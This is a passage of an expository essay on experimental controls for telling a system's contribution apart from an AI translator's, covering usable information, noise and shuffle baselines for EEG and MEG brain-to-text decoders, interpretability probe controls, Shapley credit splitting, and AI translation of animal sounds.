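Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's classical theory, the messages contain the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would reveal them, but they are useless to someone who can't break the code. The new measure therefore starts by fixing V, the set of prediction methods the listener can use. Each method assigns a probability to every possible answer. The listener's surprise is −log₂ of the probability assigned to the true answer, so a probability of 25 percent means 2 bits of surprise, and 100 percent means none.

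H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise about an answer Y that any method in V can achieve with the help of X. The *usable information* that X gives about Y is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

where ∅ means no help. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. The box needs the conditional form, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information usable beyond what another variable W provides:

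I_V(X→Y|W) = H_V(Y|W) − H_V(Y|W,X)

Let W be the 617-digit number, the product of two randomly chosen large primes, and let X be the two factors on the box's display. To keep the arithmetic simple, let Y be the last digit of the smaller factor. A large prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, with roughly equal chances. The last digit of the product doesn't narrow this down. If the product ends in 1, for example, the factors' last digits could be 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9.

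- A listener with unlimited computing power factors the number and has no surprise with or without the box. The box adds 0 bits.
- A listener who cannot factor the number, and knows no shortcut to the digit, can do no better than give each possibility 25 percent. The surprise is 2 bits without the box and 0 with it, because reading a digit off the display takes no skill. The box adds 2 bits.

The box gives the limited listener as much information about this one digit as the sensor gave about the soil, although here the listener already had all the data.

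Smolin's penny also gets the right score, 0 bits, because a listener who has N and the special base can already calculate the factors. If an experimenter left the base out of W, the whole apparatus would seem to add 2 bits, and the experimenter might attribute them to the penny. So W has to include everything the set-up procedure prepared.

### How weak should the translator be?

Usable information depends on the listener. Under the data processing inequality of classical information theory, computing on a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Usable information can increase this way, as Xu and colleagues point out, because decoding a message makes it more useful to someone who could not decode it. A language model does the same for a plant owner who cannot interpret a sensor's raw voltage. The owner's gain therefore comes from both the sensor and the model.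 Finding what the system contributes requires making a limited translator the listener in the formula and comparing the results with and without the channel.

The score then depends on how limited that translator is, as an experiment on neural networks shows. To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers look for the algorithm's steps in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They train a map from the activations to a step, replace the part that supposedly holds the step with the same part computed from a different input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm. This tests what would have happened otherwise, as Chalmers demands, at least for the inputs they try.

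Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ran this check with maps of different power. The task was to complete sentences. For example, after Juana and Kristi find a mango, the right completion of "Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". With a powerful enough map, the check gave a perfect score even on untrained language models, which could not do the task. Their random settings scramble the sentence but probably preserve its information, so a strong map can recover what it needs and carry out the algorithm itself. Under certain assumptions, Sutter and colleagues also proved that a map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. However, it may not be possible to learn that map from a limited number of examples.

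Weaker maps were more informative. Linear maps, which only multiply and add, scored nearly perfectly on a fully trained model with 410 million adjustable numbers, but not on the same model earlier in training. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough. We would expect this if the network was gradually learning to do computation that the map had been doing.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how powerful a map should be. Linear maps are the usual choice in both neuroscience and AI, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists consider them too permissive and others too restrictive. The problem is worse when the translator is a language model, because nobody can list everything it is able to work out. A sensible response is to try translators of several strengths and run each one on a system known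 to lack the ability, such as an untrained network, where any score comes from the translator.

Even with a well-chosen limit, the formula counts what the listener gains regardless of how the system obtained it. A sealed envelope containing the two factors of a 617-digit number would give a limited listener the same 2 bits as a box that had calculated them. The listener can tell the two apart by choosing a new number after the envelope is sealed.

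## Which experiments separate the system's contribution from the translator's?

In seven test designs, experimenters change the signal, the translator or the system itself and see what happens to the words. Many of the best examples come from decoders that use a language model to translate brain recordings into text. Nobody doubts that the brain is intelligent, so the only question is whether the text contains any information from it.

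### Blank the channel or feed it noise

The simplest test is to unplug the probe, or replace its readings with random numbers, and keep everything else the same. If the output gets worse, the words depend on something in the signal, and if it doesn't, the system was contributing nothing.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records faint voltages through electrodes on the scalp. In 2022 Wang and Ji connected EEG to BART, an early language model, and trained the combined system to write out the sentence a person was reading. Their recordings came from ZuCo, a public collection of EEG from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. Nobody had checked how well such decoders did without brain data. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of the decoder on real EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each on both kinds of input. They repeated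 the experiment with two other language models, PEGASUS and T5.

The scores below are for BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also appear in the true sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART | T5 | BART with teacher forcing | T5 with teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 16.64 | 39.31 | 43.50 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 15.42 | 39.34 | 43.53 |
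| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 15.95 | 39.67 | 43.47 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 15.54 | 39.69 | 43.63 |

BART did slightly better with noise throughout than with EEG throughout. T5 did about one point better with EEG, a very small difference that may come from something in the signal.

Teacher forcing gives the decoder the true preceding words before it chooses each next word. This is normal in training, but earlier EEG studies had also used it in testing. It roughly tripled the scores and would be impossible in real use, because nobody knows in advance what a paralysed patient is trying to say. For one film review, the EEG decoder and the noise decoder produced identical text under teacher forcing. Without it, the EEG decoder turned a lukewarm remark about the film into a sentence about someone's election to the House of Representatives in 1946, and the noise decoder wrote about a degree from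 the University of Virginia. Outputs often began with "He was", as sentences in Wikipedia biographies do.

Training a copy of the decoder on noise matters as much as testing on noise. A decoder trained only on EEG may fail on random numbers because they are unfamiliar, even if it never extracted a word from the EEG. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, therefore treats failure on noise, by itself, as weak evidence that a decoder uses the brain signal. Success on noise is much easier to interpret.

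Newer decoders have a mixed record under the same control. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained and tested eight models on ZuCo with noise in place of EEG, and could not statistically distinguish the scores from those with EEG. They blame the recordings, because EEG drifts from day to day and ZuCo's readers did not repeat sentences across sessions. So they recorded a new dataset, COFETT, in which people silently recalled the same sentences 4 or 16 times. They also measured the correlation between numbers computed from the EEG and numbers representing the sentence's meaning, rather than comparing words. For T5 the correlation was 16.88 percent with EEG and 6.31 percent with noise.

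That is more encouraging, but recognising another recording of a familiar sentence is easier than writing out a new one. Each of the eight models also has the same published noise score on COFETT as on ZuCo, to two decimal places, even though the recordings and sentences differ. Unless this is a coincidence, the team may not have run the noise test separately on COFETT.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, designed a decoder called SemKey to depend on the EEG at every word. They compared it with Wang and Ji's decoder and with GLIM, a decoder from 2025, without teacher forcing. Their measure was the percentage of meaningful words, such as nouns and verbs, that each decoder recovered:

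| Decoder | Real EEG | Noise | Output on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ji's | 2.04% | 2.04% | The same sentence every time |
| GLIM | 1.24% | 0.56% | Fluent, generic sentences |
| SemKey | 2.71% | 0.04% | Gibberish |

Gibberish is an improvement, since a reader can see that something has gone wrong. But SemKey still misses more than 97 percent of the meaningful words, and it beats a decoder that ignores its input by only 0.67 points. It does better on the easier task of matching its output to the right sentence among 24 candidates. The right sentence was the closest match in 16 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for guessing. Some information is getting through, but far too little to write out what a person is reading.

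*EEGHyena2* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) found that EEG clearly distinguishes words like "comedy" from words like "the" when many recordings are averaged, but the evidence for a single word is weak. The decoder therefore combines evidence from a whole sentence, and a language model helps choose among a limited set of candidate words.

The noise must also preserve everything about the input except the brain signal. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, had seemed to give much better results. A method that d'Ascoli and colleagues published in 2025 cuts the recording into three-second windows, one starting at each word a listener hears, and decodes all the windows in a sentence together. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, noticed that neighbouring windows overlap. The overlap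 reveals how long each word lasted, which is a clue to the word itself because some words, such as "the", are shorter than most.

Researchers replaced the MEG recording with one continuous artificial signal and cut it into overlapping windows at the same points. The decoder chose correctly among the 50 most common words 22.0 percent of the time, against 22.3 percent with real MEG. A decoder that received only the intervals between words scored 22.9 percent. When the researchers generated separate noise for each window, so that the windows no longer overlapped, accuracy fell to 5.8 percent. If they had tried only that kind of noise, they would have concluded that the decoder was using brain activity.

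Keeping the best of many outputs can also invalidate the test. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, notes that people have obtained convincing pictures from randomised brain data by generating many and picking the best. The experimenter should fix the number of attempts in advance and allow the same number when the input is noise.

### Swap in someone else's signal

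In this experiment, the translator receives a real signal from the wrong individual or the wrong moment. The words should then fit the individual or moment the signal came from, as in the message-passing tests with the key and the cup. Because the translator is familiar with real signals, a bad result is harder to blame on strange input.

The usual version reassigns signals at random. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) describes pairing test sentences with the wrong EEG, running the same decoder on several different shuffles, and comparing each person's average shuffled score with their score on correctly paired data. The shuffled score is a better baseline than theoretical chance because it includes whatever the language model can achieve by producing typical sentences.

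Shuffling can exaggerate the system's contribution, however. After finding the timing problem, Jayalath and Parker Jones built a decoder that handles each word separately, combines five recordings of it, and lets a language model choose a plausible sentence. They tested it on short requests a patient might make, and counted the percentage of words it got wrong:

| Input | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| Brain recordings without the language model | 74.3% |
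| Language model without brain recordings | 73.8% |
| Both | 36.6% |
| Language model with shuffled brain data | 88.3% |
| Language model with noise | 97.1% |

Adding the brain recordings halves the language model's errors. Shuffled recordings give worse results than none, because they lead the language model into errors. The correct recordings therefore have a larger advantage over shuffled ones (51.7 points) than over none (37.2 points).

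The same problem affects *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026), which describes a decoder that first extracts a few "anchors" from the EEG and then has a language model write a sentence around them. Replacing these with random anchors made the output much worse, while replacing them with perfect ones improved it by a smaller amount. The perfect anchors show how well the translator could do with an ideal signal. But the comparison has no condition without anchors, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from random anchors making the output worse than having no anchors would.

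A good donor signal matches the original in everything except the state under test. In their COFETT recordings, Zhang and colleagues found that two EEG signals were most alike when they came from the same person on the same day. Whether the person was thinking of the same sentence made only a small further difference. Swapping signals between two people therefore changes a great deal besides the sentence.

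A swap also moves every unwanted clue in the signal. Swapping whole sentences between recordings in the MEG experiment, for example, would have moved the overlapping windows too. The decoder would have followed the donor's word lengths and passed the test without using brain activity.

### Blind the translator to everything else

The translator often knows what kind of system it is speaking for, and it can give a good answer from that alone. To test for this, the experimenter keeps the signal the same but removes species names, labels and descriptions of the setting from the prompt. The system gets credit for whatever the translator can still get right. A stronger test is to give the translator false labels. If the experimenter connects the probe to a fern but tells the translator it is a cactus, and the replies change to suit a cactus, those changes came from the label.

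Jayalath and Parker Jones show how much a short description can add. When they gave the language model a generic prompt instead of one describing the patients' situation, the error rate rose from 36.6 to 55.2 percent on the same brain recordings.

Labels can also reach the system outside the prompt. Wang and colleagues describe adding information such as the reader's identity and the dataset to SemKey's EEG encoder. The second ZuCo collection contains Wikipedia sentences and no film reviews, so its label reveals the kind of text. SemKey identified the kind of text correctly 83.5 percent of the time, and some of that success could come from the label. The order of a recording can also act as a label. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* recounts a 2009 experiment in which a decoder recognised which of five words people were imagining 45.5 percent of the time, because each word was recorded in its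 own block of the session. When the words came in mixed order, accuracy fell to chance.

A lower score after blinding doesn't prove that the system contributed nothing, because some signals make sense only in context. A voltage, for example, means little to someone who doesn't know what produced it. Blinding may also be incomplete, because the signal itself can reveal the context. A pot that stays at 3 percent moisture all winter probably contains a cactus, and the model may infer that.

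### Plant a fact that the translator lacks

A language model keeps its general knowledge however well the experimenter blinds it. The experimenter can control for this by adding arbitrary information to the system, for example by drawing lots to decide whether to water the pot. With an AI system, the information can be more specific. If a network is trained to remember a random four-digit code that the translator never sees, a blind guess has one chance in 10,000 of being right, so a correct answer on the first attempt almost certainly came from the network. Some researchers instead give the system information about an invented person, including a name, job and opinions.

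The planted material has to be new to every part of the translator, including the parts that its developers trained for the task. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes a 2025 audit by Yin and colleagues of the decoder UniCoRN. Its developers had tested it on participants held out of training, but other participants had read the same sentences in the training data. UniCoRN scored 58.1 on BLEU-1 in the original test and 18.5 on sentences that were not in its training data. It had apparently learned the sentences during training.

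This test is very good at ruling out lucky guesses, but it only covers the planted fact. An experimenter may train a code into a network so thoroughly that it is far easier to find than anything the network learned through ordinary training. A translator could then report the code correctly and confabulate about everything else. The test also doesn't show that the system can use the fact, since a device that only stores data, such as a memory stick, would pass.

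### Weaken the translator

Experimenters can make the translator as simple as possible, so that a right answer is better evidence of the system's contribution. Researchers who study neural networks often do this with *probes*, small models that they train to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, the network may already represent the difference between nouns and verbs, or the probe may have learned it from its training examples.

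Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the second possibility. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a standard set of 45 grammatical labels. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a label at random, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might be a preposition every time. Nothing in English explains these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They then defined

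selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the small network could learn almost any labels, so its 97.3 percent is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank a network's layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

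That explanation also exposes a weakness in the method. To look up a random label, the probe has to identify the word using information from the network, so a high score on random labels may be partly due to the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe working through prompts scored 74.48 percent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

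The method works better when the control matches the shortcut researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines activations from different points in a model's written-out reasoning. Some of them help the model when researchers insert them elsewhere, and early ones help more often. A probe could therefore predict whether an activation will help from its position alone, so the control shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

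Another control leaves the translator unchanged and removes what the system has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for making so many statistical comparisons. The equivalent for AI is to analyse a neural network with random settings, as Sutter and colleagues did with their maps.

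Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on a popular method for explaining language models. The method starts with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "words about deadlines". In a separate prompt, a language model uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The description's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

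In many settings the random networks scored close to the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also scrambled a trained network's input as a control, so that the same word no longer produced the same numbers each time. The score then fell nearly to chance, so a high score requires consistent input. Even a random network responds consistently to a given word, and a description of that response, such as "the word 'river'", can be accurate.

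Trained networks may still contain more than random ones. The random networks did noticeably worse among the smallest models. Their features also tended to respond to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. The average score doesn't measure that difference. A description of a network can be accurate without showing what the network has learned.

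### Predict what the system will do next

A good description should help someone predict behaviour that it wasn't written to explain. Suppose a houseplant's translator produces the sentence "I use most of my water in the early afternoon". The experimenter can move the plant to a different window, ask two forecasters to predict its water use, give only one of them the sentence, and then weigh the pot every hour. The system gets credit only if the sentence improves the forecast, because both forecasters may already know that plants generally use more water in bright light.

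Giving a third forecaster a sentence about another plant also helps. If that forecaster does just as well, the words describe plants in general.

The new conditions have to differ enough from the old ones to separate competing explanations. Heap and colleagues' scores already come from predictions about fresh passages, but random networks did well because the passages contained the same words. More generally, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well, and that they may make different predictions only in situations nobody has tried. The plant, for example, might use water in the afternoon because of the light or because the heating comes on at noon. Moving the pot to a darker but equally warm room would distinguish the two explanations.

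Even excellent predictions don't show that the system is clever. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, and the moon does no astronomy.

### Intervene on the system

A swap changes only the message, so it can't show whether the message reflects the system. In an intervention, the experimenter changes the system and leaves the translator unchanged. If the replies reflect the plant's state, watering it should stop the complaints about thirst. Changes that don't matter, such as turning the pot, should not affect the replies. Larger amounts of water should change the replies more.

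Interventions are usually the most convincing evidence that words depend on a system, but they also need a control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the tool for reading the network instead of the network. In one test of fact editing, they copied selected features from the activations for "Tokyo" into those for "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language.

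If a sparse autoencoder has found the network's real features, random ones should do much worse. On edits made by copying features, a properly trained autoencoder scored 0.72, and one that had to stay close to its random starting point scored 0.73. This comparison is a little unfair to the trained autoencoder, because the constrained one could still turn each feature by up to about 37 degrees. With completely fixed random directions, the score was between 0.57 and 0.62, a real gap but smaller than most people would expect. The test also trains a selector to decide which features to copy, and with tens of thousands to choose from, the selector can account for much of the score.

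If an experimenter disables part of a network and the words don't change, this doesn't prove that the part was irrelevant, because another part may have taken over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as a common problem in large networks, where several routes can each produce the same behaviour.

### Splitting the credit

These tests often show that both parts contribute, and people then want to know how much each one did. An experimenter can answer this, up to a point, by measuring four combinations. Suppose the scores below are the proportion of questions answered correctly:

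| | Minimal translator | Full translator |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Real signal from the system | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The system and the full translator together raise the score by 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90. How much of this the system adds depends on which part comes first. With a minimal translator, the system adds 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. With the full translator already in place, it adds 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, takes the average over both orders:

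system's share = ½ (0.30 + 0.35) = 0.325

translator's share = ½ [(0.55 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.40)] = ½ (0.45 + 0.50) = 0.475

The two shares add up to 0.80. The translator accounts for about 59 percent of the improvement and the system for about 41 percent. Someone demonstrating the system would hide this split by reporting only the final 0.90, as would a critic who mentioned only that the translator gets 0.55 without any signal.

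The parts hardly interact in this example. Separately they add 0.30 and 0.45, which makes 0.75, and the remaining 0.05 appears only when they work together. The Shapley value gives each part half of that. When the interaction is large, the same shares can describe completely different situations:

| Situation | Neither | System only | Translator only | Both | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds something separately | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 each |
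| Either is enough alone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 each |
| Neither is any use alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 each |

A strong chess computer speaking through a language model that also plays strong chess belongs in the second row. A coded signal paired with the only translator that can read it belongs in the third. Anyone who publishes the shares should therefore also publish all four scores.

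The shares also depend on what "without the system" means. Jayalath and Parker Jones measured three of the four scores for a real case: 0.257 of words correct from the brain recordings alone, 0.262 from the language model alone and 0.634 from both. They didn't measure the score with neither, but blind guessing from their list of 92 words would get about 0.01. The brain and the language model then get equal shares of 0.31. If the language model receives noise instead of nothing, its score alone drops to 0.029, and the shares become 0.43 for the brain and 0.20 for the language model, even though the decoder and the recordings are the same. The first calculation seems fairer, because noise makes the language model perform worse than it could.

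### Why a thermometer passes

Suppose someone connects a thermometer to a language model, and it produces the reply "It's 31 degrees in here, so close the blinds now and open the windows after ten tonight." Replacing the reading with noise ruins the advice, swapping in a reading from a cold cellar produces advice for a cold cellar, and heating the room changes the advice accordingly. The thermometer therefore passes all three tests. It would even pass the planting test if someone set the temperature by drawing lots. The thermometer contributes a lot, because the advice would be useless without it, but it only registers the temperature, and the language model does the planning.

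All of these tests can show that information came from the system, but to show competence, the experimenter also has to give the system a task. The translator should be simple, and the experimenter should fix in advance how it presents problems and reads off answers. The problems should be new, so that nobody could have stored the answers in the system, and the translator should be unable to solve them alone. The system then has to turn each problem into an answer. A chess computer can do this with a translator that only converts moves into notation, but the thermometer can't, because it reads 31 degrees whichever problem it is given.

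A comparison system is still necessary, since a translator may get more out of a signal than anyone expected. The comparison system should receive the same problems and send equally detailed signals but lack the ability being tested, like an untrained copy of a neural network. It also helps to damage the part of the original system thought to produce the ability. The ability should then disappear while the system keeps sending signals, which shows that the damage didn't merely stop the signals from reaching the translator.

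By this standard even a thermostat has some competence of its own, though very little. It compares the temperature with whatever setting it is given and turns the heating on or off, without the help of a language model.

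## Do AI translators of animal sounds report what the animals mean?

Most of the tests so far need an experimenter who knows the right answer. Pfungst knew which number was on the horse's card, and the ZuCo dataset records which sentence each volunteer was reading. Nobody knows the correct English translation of a sperm whale's clicks, so an AI translator could get every translation wrong without anyone noticing.

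Current AI systems are fairly good at labelling animal sounds, but nobody has shown that any of them can translate. An observer can label a call "vervet monkey, alarm call" without knowing what it means to other monkeys, whereas a translation would be something like "Leopard, get up a tree". Journalists disagree about how close translation is, partly because the word "decode" can mean either task. Pilcher (2026), in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*, wrote that people are on the verge of conversing meaningfully with animals. Two weeks earlier, Euronews' *Can AI help us talk to animals?* (2026) had called translation a distant prospect.

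### What the current systems do

*NatureLM-audio* (2024) introduced a model of the same name from the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that applies AI to animal communication. A user supplies a recording and a written question, such as which species is calling, and a language model with an audio component generates the answer. Its developers trained it on recordings paired with text.

The latest results come from Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*. On BirdSet, a collection of outdoor recordings, the newest general version of the model named the right bird 57.0 percent of the time on average. Two general-purpose audio models scored 1.2 and 0.1 percent. The team also trained a version specifically to recognise biological categories. The guessing scores below come from a separate run of the same benchmark, where text-only language models answered without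 the audio.

| Task | Specially trained version | Guessing without the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Is a bird present? | 91.5% | 50% |
| Is there an alarm call? | 69.9% | 50% |
| Is there a begging call? | 74.6% | 50% |
| Which behaviour is this? (multiple choice) | 87.1% | 31–33% |
| Describe the recording freely (match with a reference text, out of 100) | 1.2 | 0 |

The last score penalizes correct answers that are worded differently, though Plachouras and colleagues also consider free description weak. Even a perfect description would not be a translation. For example, one reference text describes a female tawny owl hooting harshly in response to at least three males, but does not state what any of the owls conveyed.

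These scores measure agreement with human labels. A model's answer of "alarm call" counts as correct if a person gave that recording the same label. If the person misjudged what the animal was doing, a model that repeats the mistake is still scored as correct.

Plachouras and colleagues deserve credit for also testing three of the models on noise. One of them, Qwen3-Omni, detected birds 90.0 percent of the time with real recordings and 50.0 percent with noise, so its answers depended on the sound. The results for call types are harder to interpret. The original NatureLM-audio scored 49.9 with recordings and 15.3 with noise, but its score with recordings was only 3.5 points higher than a text-only model's. That model scored 46.4 by ticking all five call types every time, and it never gave a completely correct answer.

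A version of NatureLM-audio trained to measure sound estimated the average pitch of calls from unfamiliar species with a typical error of 125 Hz, while a text-only model given no recording was off by only 79 Hz. Plachouras and colleagues take the trained version's result as a sign that it had learned to measure pitch instead of recalling what is normal for a species, even though the text-only model did better. On familiar species, the trained version's error was 253 Hz and the text-only model's was 4,235 Hz, but recalling what is normal for those species could have helped the trained version.

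Google's DolphinGemma, announced in 2025, converts dolphin sounds into a sequence of units and predicts which sound comes next, much as a chatbot predicts the next word fragment. It doesn't produce English. Komando (2026) reports in *Scientists built an AI that can nearly talk to dolphins* that Google trained it on 40 years of recordings. A model can learn from such recordings which whistle usually follows another without any information about what either whistle means.

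Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, studies sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica. The whales exchange *codas*, short patterns of clicks such as five evenly spaced ones. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) summarises the main finding, by Sharma and colleagues, that whales frequently use at least 143 combinations of rhythm, tempo and two subtler kinds of variation. Nobody knows how many of these combinations differ in meaning. CETI has also built WhAM, a model that generates artificial codas. Its developers call it a step towards a "translative" model, but it turns sounds into other sounds, not into English.

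### Choosing a translator by how plausible its English is

CETI's researchers have also worked out how real translation might be possible without a dictionary. In Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, the starting point is a large set of candidate translators. Each candidate f turns any whale text x into English. A language model supplies the prior, ρ, which is the probability it gives to a piece of English text. The method then picks the candidate with the highest value of

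ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ))

In other words, it chooses the translator whose output is the most plausible English over all m recordings.

A language model could help catch translation errors, because its probabilities reflect facts as well as grammar. GPT-3 rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father". A translator that mixed up those two words would keep producing improbable sentences. One mistake might go unnoticed, but to keep its sentences plausible, the translator would have to make many other mistakes that fit with the first.

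Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with Welsh. Suppose an English speaker knows that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat small crustaceans. The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog".

1. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat".
2. "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so it means "shark".
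3. Sharks also eat "eog", which must be salmon.
4. Salmon eat "bennog", which must be herring.

Nobody needed a Welsh dictionary, but the Welsh sentences had to describe the same food chain as the English ones. In a mathematical version of this example, the error of the chosen translator is at most roughly

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

In this formula, n is the number of things the English facts cover, r is the number the whales refer to, and d is the average number of facts about each thing. The agreement α runs from 0, where the two sets of facts are unrelated, to 1, where they match. More recordings (a larger m) shrink the second term but not the first. If α halves, d must quadruple to keep the first term the same. Under the theory, complex languages are therefore easier to translate. If whales communicate only a few simple facts, several translations will fit equally well however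 long CETI records.

A second model assumes nothing about how the language is built. It relies on texts that make no sense in either language because the world rules them out. The error grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate translators and shrinks with the number of different texts in the animals' language. Putnam could find any program in a rock because nothing limited his translation. Here, too, having more candidate translators means more evidence is needed to identify the right one.

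Both results assume that a correct translator is among the candidates and that every text has its own English equivalent. Goldwasser and colleagues checked the results on two computer-generated languages, one with ten words and the other with 100,000 numbered sentences. They also warn that finding the best translator might take an impractical amount of computing.

### Where the giant squid comes from

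The method always picks a candidate, because one candidate's English will be more plausible than the others' even if codas only identify the caller or the recordings are of rain. In those cases the guarantee of accuracy no longer holds, but the output may look just as good.

The prior also influences the subject of the winning translator's output. Goldwasser and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-3 gives to two sentences. By itself, "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" was about 13 times as likely as "I just ate a giant squid". After the words "A sperm whale said:", the squid sentence became more than 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger one. They reasonably present this as a way to steer the search towards things whales might communicate. But GPT-3 associates whales with squid because people have written about what whales eat. A translator chosen with this prior will tend to produce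 sentences about squid, so such a sentence is weak evidence that any whale mentioned one.

They also suggest that a translator could write its own background notes. If it inferred that whales measure time in naps, it could add this to the prompt, and the translation "I just dove for 6 naps" would become more plausible. But a wrong note would also make later mistakes more plausible.

An extended version of the theory allows translations to lose information and has to balance plausibility against that loss. If plausibility gets too much weight, the translator that scores best turns every recording into the same likely phrase, such as "Hello". Goldwasser and colleagues also raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. With the Cambridge museum's dodo, the conversation can already seem natural to the human, although no signal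 comes from the dodo.

### The shuffle test

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a way to catch invented translations without knowing the right ones. Their test works like this:

1. Divide the recorded exchange into segments, one for each animal's turn.
2. Translate every segment separately, without showing the translator the others.
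3. Put the translations in their true order, and make a second copy in a random order.
4. Ask a language model which copy is more natural and coherent. Ask again with the copies in the opposite positions, because some models favour whichever comes first.
5. Repeat with other random orders. The score is the proportion of comparisons that the true order wins, so guessing gives 0.5.

In their imaginary example, a young whale suggests a dive, its mother answers that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the calf objects that it was fifty. The objection makes sense only after the mother's answer, so a translator that invents each line separately could hardly produce this sequence except by luck.

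Paradise and colleagues ran their experiments on human languages with little online text and on artificial languages that GPT-5 invented for fictional aliens, not on whales. Language models translated the languages, and GPT-5 judged the order. GPT-4 then scored the same translations against English reference texts, so the team could check whether the two kinds of score agreed.

| | Wikipedia articles | Invented languages |
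|---|---|---|
| Languages | Tulu, Dhivehi, Lao, Abkhazian, Uighur, Khmer, Moroccan Tamazight, Sanskrit, Santali, Yakut | Ten, including one for aliens who converse through rock using neutrinos |
| Segments | Paragraphs | Sentences |
| Translators compared | 15 | 13 |
| Correlation across translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Correlation across languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

These correlations are high for a test that uses no correct translations, but they come from averages. For single Wikipedia articles the correlation was 0.54, partly because the English article was often not a direct translation of the other.

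The invented languages are a less convincing stand-in for whale communication. GPT-5 wrote the languages, the sample texts and the reference translations, served as one of the translators, and judged the results. Each translator also received a description of the language and its speakers of at least 67,000 characters. CETI has no comparable description for codas, and producing one would be most of its work. The experiments show that the test can rank translators of a language with translatable content, but they can't show that animal sounds are such a language.

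### Can fiction pass?

A Santali article about a railway line in the Indian city of Patna shows why it matters to translate paragraphs separately. Given six paragraphs together, GPT-3.5 produced a continuous essay about forest people and wild animals, and GPT-4 produced one about a religious tradition. Neither essay has anything to do with railways, but either could pass the shuffle test, because an essay invented in one go can have a sensible order.

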